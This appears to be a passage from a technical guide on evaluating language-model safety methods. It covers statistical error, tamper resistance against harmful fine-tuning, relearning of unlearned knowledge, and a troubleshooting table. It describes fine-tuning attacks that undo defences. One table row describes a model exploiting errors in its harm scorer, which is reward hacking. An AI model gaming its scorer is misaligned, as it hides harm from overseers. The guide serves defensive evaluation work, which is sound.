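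### Sampling error

Even a perfect scorer leaves the error from testing a limited number of prompts. With n independent prompts and a harm rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 700 prompts and a rate of 0.35, the standard error is 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.315 to 0.385. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.025 if the two sets of prompts are independent. A gap of two percentage points between methods may therefore be noise.

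If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can do better by comparing them prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose the first model alone fails on 20 of the 700 prompts, and the second alone fails on 6 others. The gap is 14 prompts, or two percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so it is probably real. If the counts were instead 107 and 93, the gap would be the same but its standard error would be two points.

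Related prompts carry less information than independent ones. If the 700 prompts are 70 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the standard error is 0.057 instead of 0.018. Sampling several answers to each prompt has a similar effect. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones.

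None of these formulas includes the variation between training runs. For constraint-aware descent on the mathematics task with Qwen-3.5-4B, the harmful share had a standard deviation of 0.052 over three runs, nearly three times the sampling error. More test prompts would not reduce that variation, so a developer comparing training methods also needs more runs.

### When the test finds no failures

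A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n. For 700 prompts, the limit is 0.43%, or about one failure in 234.

A developer needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure to support a failure rate limit of one in 10,000. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs about 37,400 prompts with no detected failures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would also raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 prompts, which people would have to check.

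These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Someone looking for a jailbreak chooses the prompts most likely to work, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests does not bound how often an attacker will succeed.

### Reading the tail

Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as harmful if their classifier gives it a probability of harm above 0.4. The table shows how the initial safety training changed the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, before any fine-tuning on poisoned data.

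| Measure | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers | 0.430 | 0.350 |
| Median harm probability | 0.365 | 0.296 |
| 90th percentile | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| 95th percentile | 0.824 | 0.867 |
| 99th percentile | 0.938 | 0.961 |

The typical answer became safer, while the worst tenth became slightly worse. The changes in the tail are small and based on few prompts, with only seven above the 99th percentile. The classifier's probability also doesn't measure severity. A developer should therefore read the worst answers as well as check their scores.

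Constraint-aware descent showed a similar pattern on Qwen-3.5-9B. It kept the harmful share steady, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857, depending on the task. Undefended fine-tuning raised it further, to between 0.885 and 0.947.

### Checking that the model still works

A general test such as MMLU-Pro is a reasonable start. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. However, a stable MMLU-Pro score does not rule out damage elsewhere. TAR's mathematics score collapsed while its MMLU score fell only moderately.

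The developer should therefore also test the model's intended skills and count how often it refuses harmless requests. For a robot, the equivalent measure of usefulness is the reward. Usefulness scores have sampling error too. Entesari and Fazlyab used 200 questions per task, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.2.

### Training on without the constraint

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, provide a good template for the sixth check. They applied six defences to four public models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points, spaced more closely early in training, and ran the same training on the undefended models for comparison.

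In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The rise averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Measuring capability at the same points helps interpret the exceptions. The VAA defence kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Testing only at the end would have missed the peak, and an attacker can keep any intermediate version of the model.

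A flat start to such a curve may only mean that training had hardly begun, because Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps. They ran each combination once on a single data set, so the small differences between defences are uncertain.

### Comparison with a model that never learned the material

A relearning curve plots performance on removed knowledge against the number of further training steps. The curve rises even for a model that never had the knowledge, because the training data teaches that knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model goes from 25% to 55% in 100 steps. If a model that never saw the material reaches 50% in the same number of steps, most of the rise is new learning. If it reaches only 27%, the unlearned model probably still had the knowledge.

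In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why the comparison needs further training as well as a test of outputs. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as fast as that model did.

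Training a comparison model from scratch is expensive, but for biology, developers can use the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. For separate facts, the test on held-out facts reduces the need for a comparison model.

The starting points of relearning curves matter too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots only each model's gain from its starting point. Models unlearned with its method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but faster than a model retrained without the data. The plot makes these speeds easy to compare but hides how much each model knew beforehand. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by saving model versions throughout unlearning and comparing those with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten material.

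### Why one recipe is not enough

The amount that one fine-tuning recipe recovers is only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. A recipe tuned on an undefended model may also work badly on a defended one because of a problem an attacker could easily fix, such as an unsuitable learning rate. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

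The developer should vary the learning rate, schedule, data, prompt format and random seed, train for longer, and report the worst result. Lee and colleagues vary the learning rate and plot the highest recovery at each step.

Choosing the worst of many runs slightly overestimates harm. If 40 settings are equally harmful and each measurement has an independent error of 0.018, the highest measurement will be about 0.039 too high on average. Scoring the selected model again on new prompts removes this bias.

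### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, condense the whole curve into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. T is the length of the attack, which is 500 steps here, with a measurement every 100 steps. The paper's formula omits the division by T, but the reported values imply it. The two scores are multiplied at each step, so a model gets little credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

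The same number can describe very different models. A safety of 0.75 with a capability of 0.4 gives 0.30, and so does a safety of 0.5 with a capability of 0.6. The integral also doesn't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden collapse halfway through, and it excludes everything after step 500.

A high score does not necessarily mean that a defence worked. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, had the highest score, 0.358. TAR had the lowest, about 0.15, even though its average safety was 0.917. A model that knew no biology would get about 25% accuracy by guessing, which gives a safety of about 0.75. TAR's safety figure implies an accuracy of only 8.3%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

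Small differences in the integral are unreliable. A Llama model trained to withstand disturbances to its internal states scored 0.321, and a similar undefended model scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per training step from 8 to 4 shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the 0.005 gap between the two models. Each test also used only 100 questions, so each safety measurement has a standard error of up to 0.05.

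*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses another summary, the sum of the model's errors on the forget set over 100 passes of relearning. An error of 0.5 for 20 passes and zero afterwards gives the same total, 10, as a constant error of 0.1. Developers who report either summary should publish the curves as well.

### What to do when a check fails

| Sign | Likely causes | Next steps |
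|---|---|---|
| The cost oscillates around the limit | Dual lag if the multiplier swings too; noisy measurements if it stays steady | For dual lag, lower the multiplier's step size or add proportional control; for noise, average more episodes or set a stricter limit |
| The mean is good but the tail is bad | Gains on easy cases offset failures on hard ones | Limit the share of bad cases or the average of the worst ones, then test on new prompts |
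| Harm is low and so is accuracy | The method damaged the model or stopped it from learning | Compare accuracy with the starting model, read some answers, and try a weaker penalty |
| The measured cost is low but people find harmful answers | The model exploits errors in the scorer | Label answers from the current model, retrain the scorer, and test with a different one |
| Accuracy on removed knowledge is well below guessing | Invalid answers or a damaged model | Check the answer format and score each option directly |
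| The removed capability returns quickly | The method hid it, or the new data teaches it | Compare with a model that never learned it, or test on held-out facts; if it was hidden, keep the weights private or filter the pretraining data |
| Safety holds at first, then collapses | A slow start to the attack, or a defence that only delays it | Train for longer and vary the learning-rate schedule |
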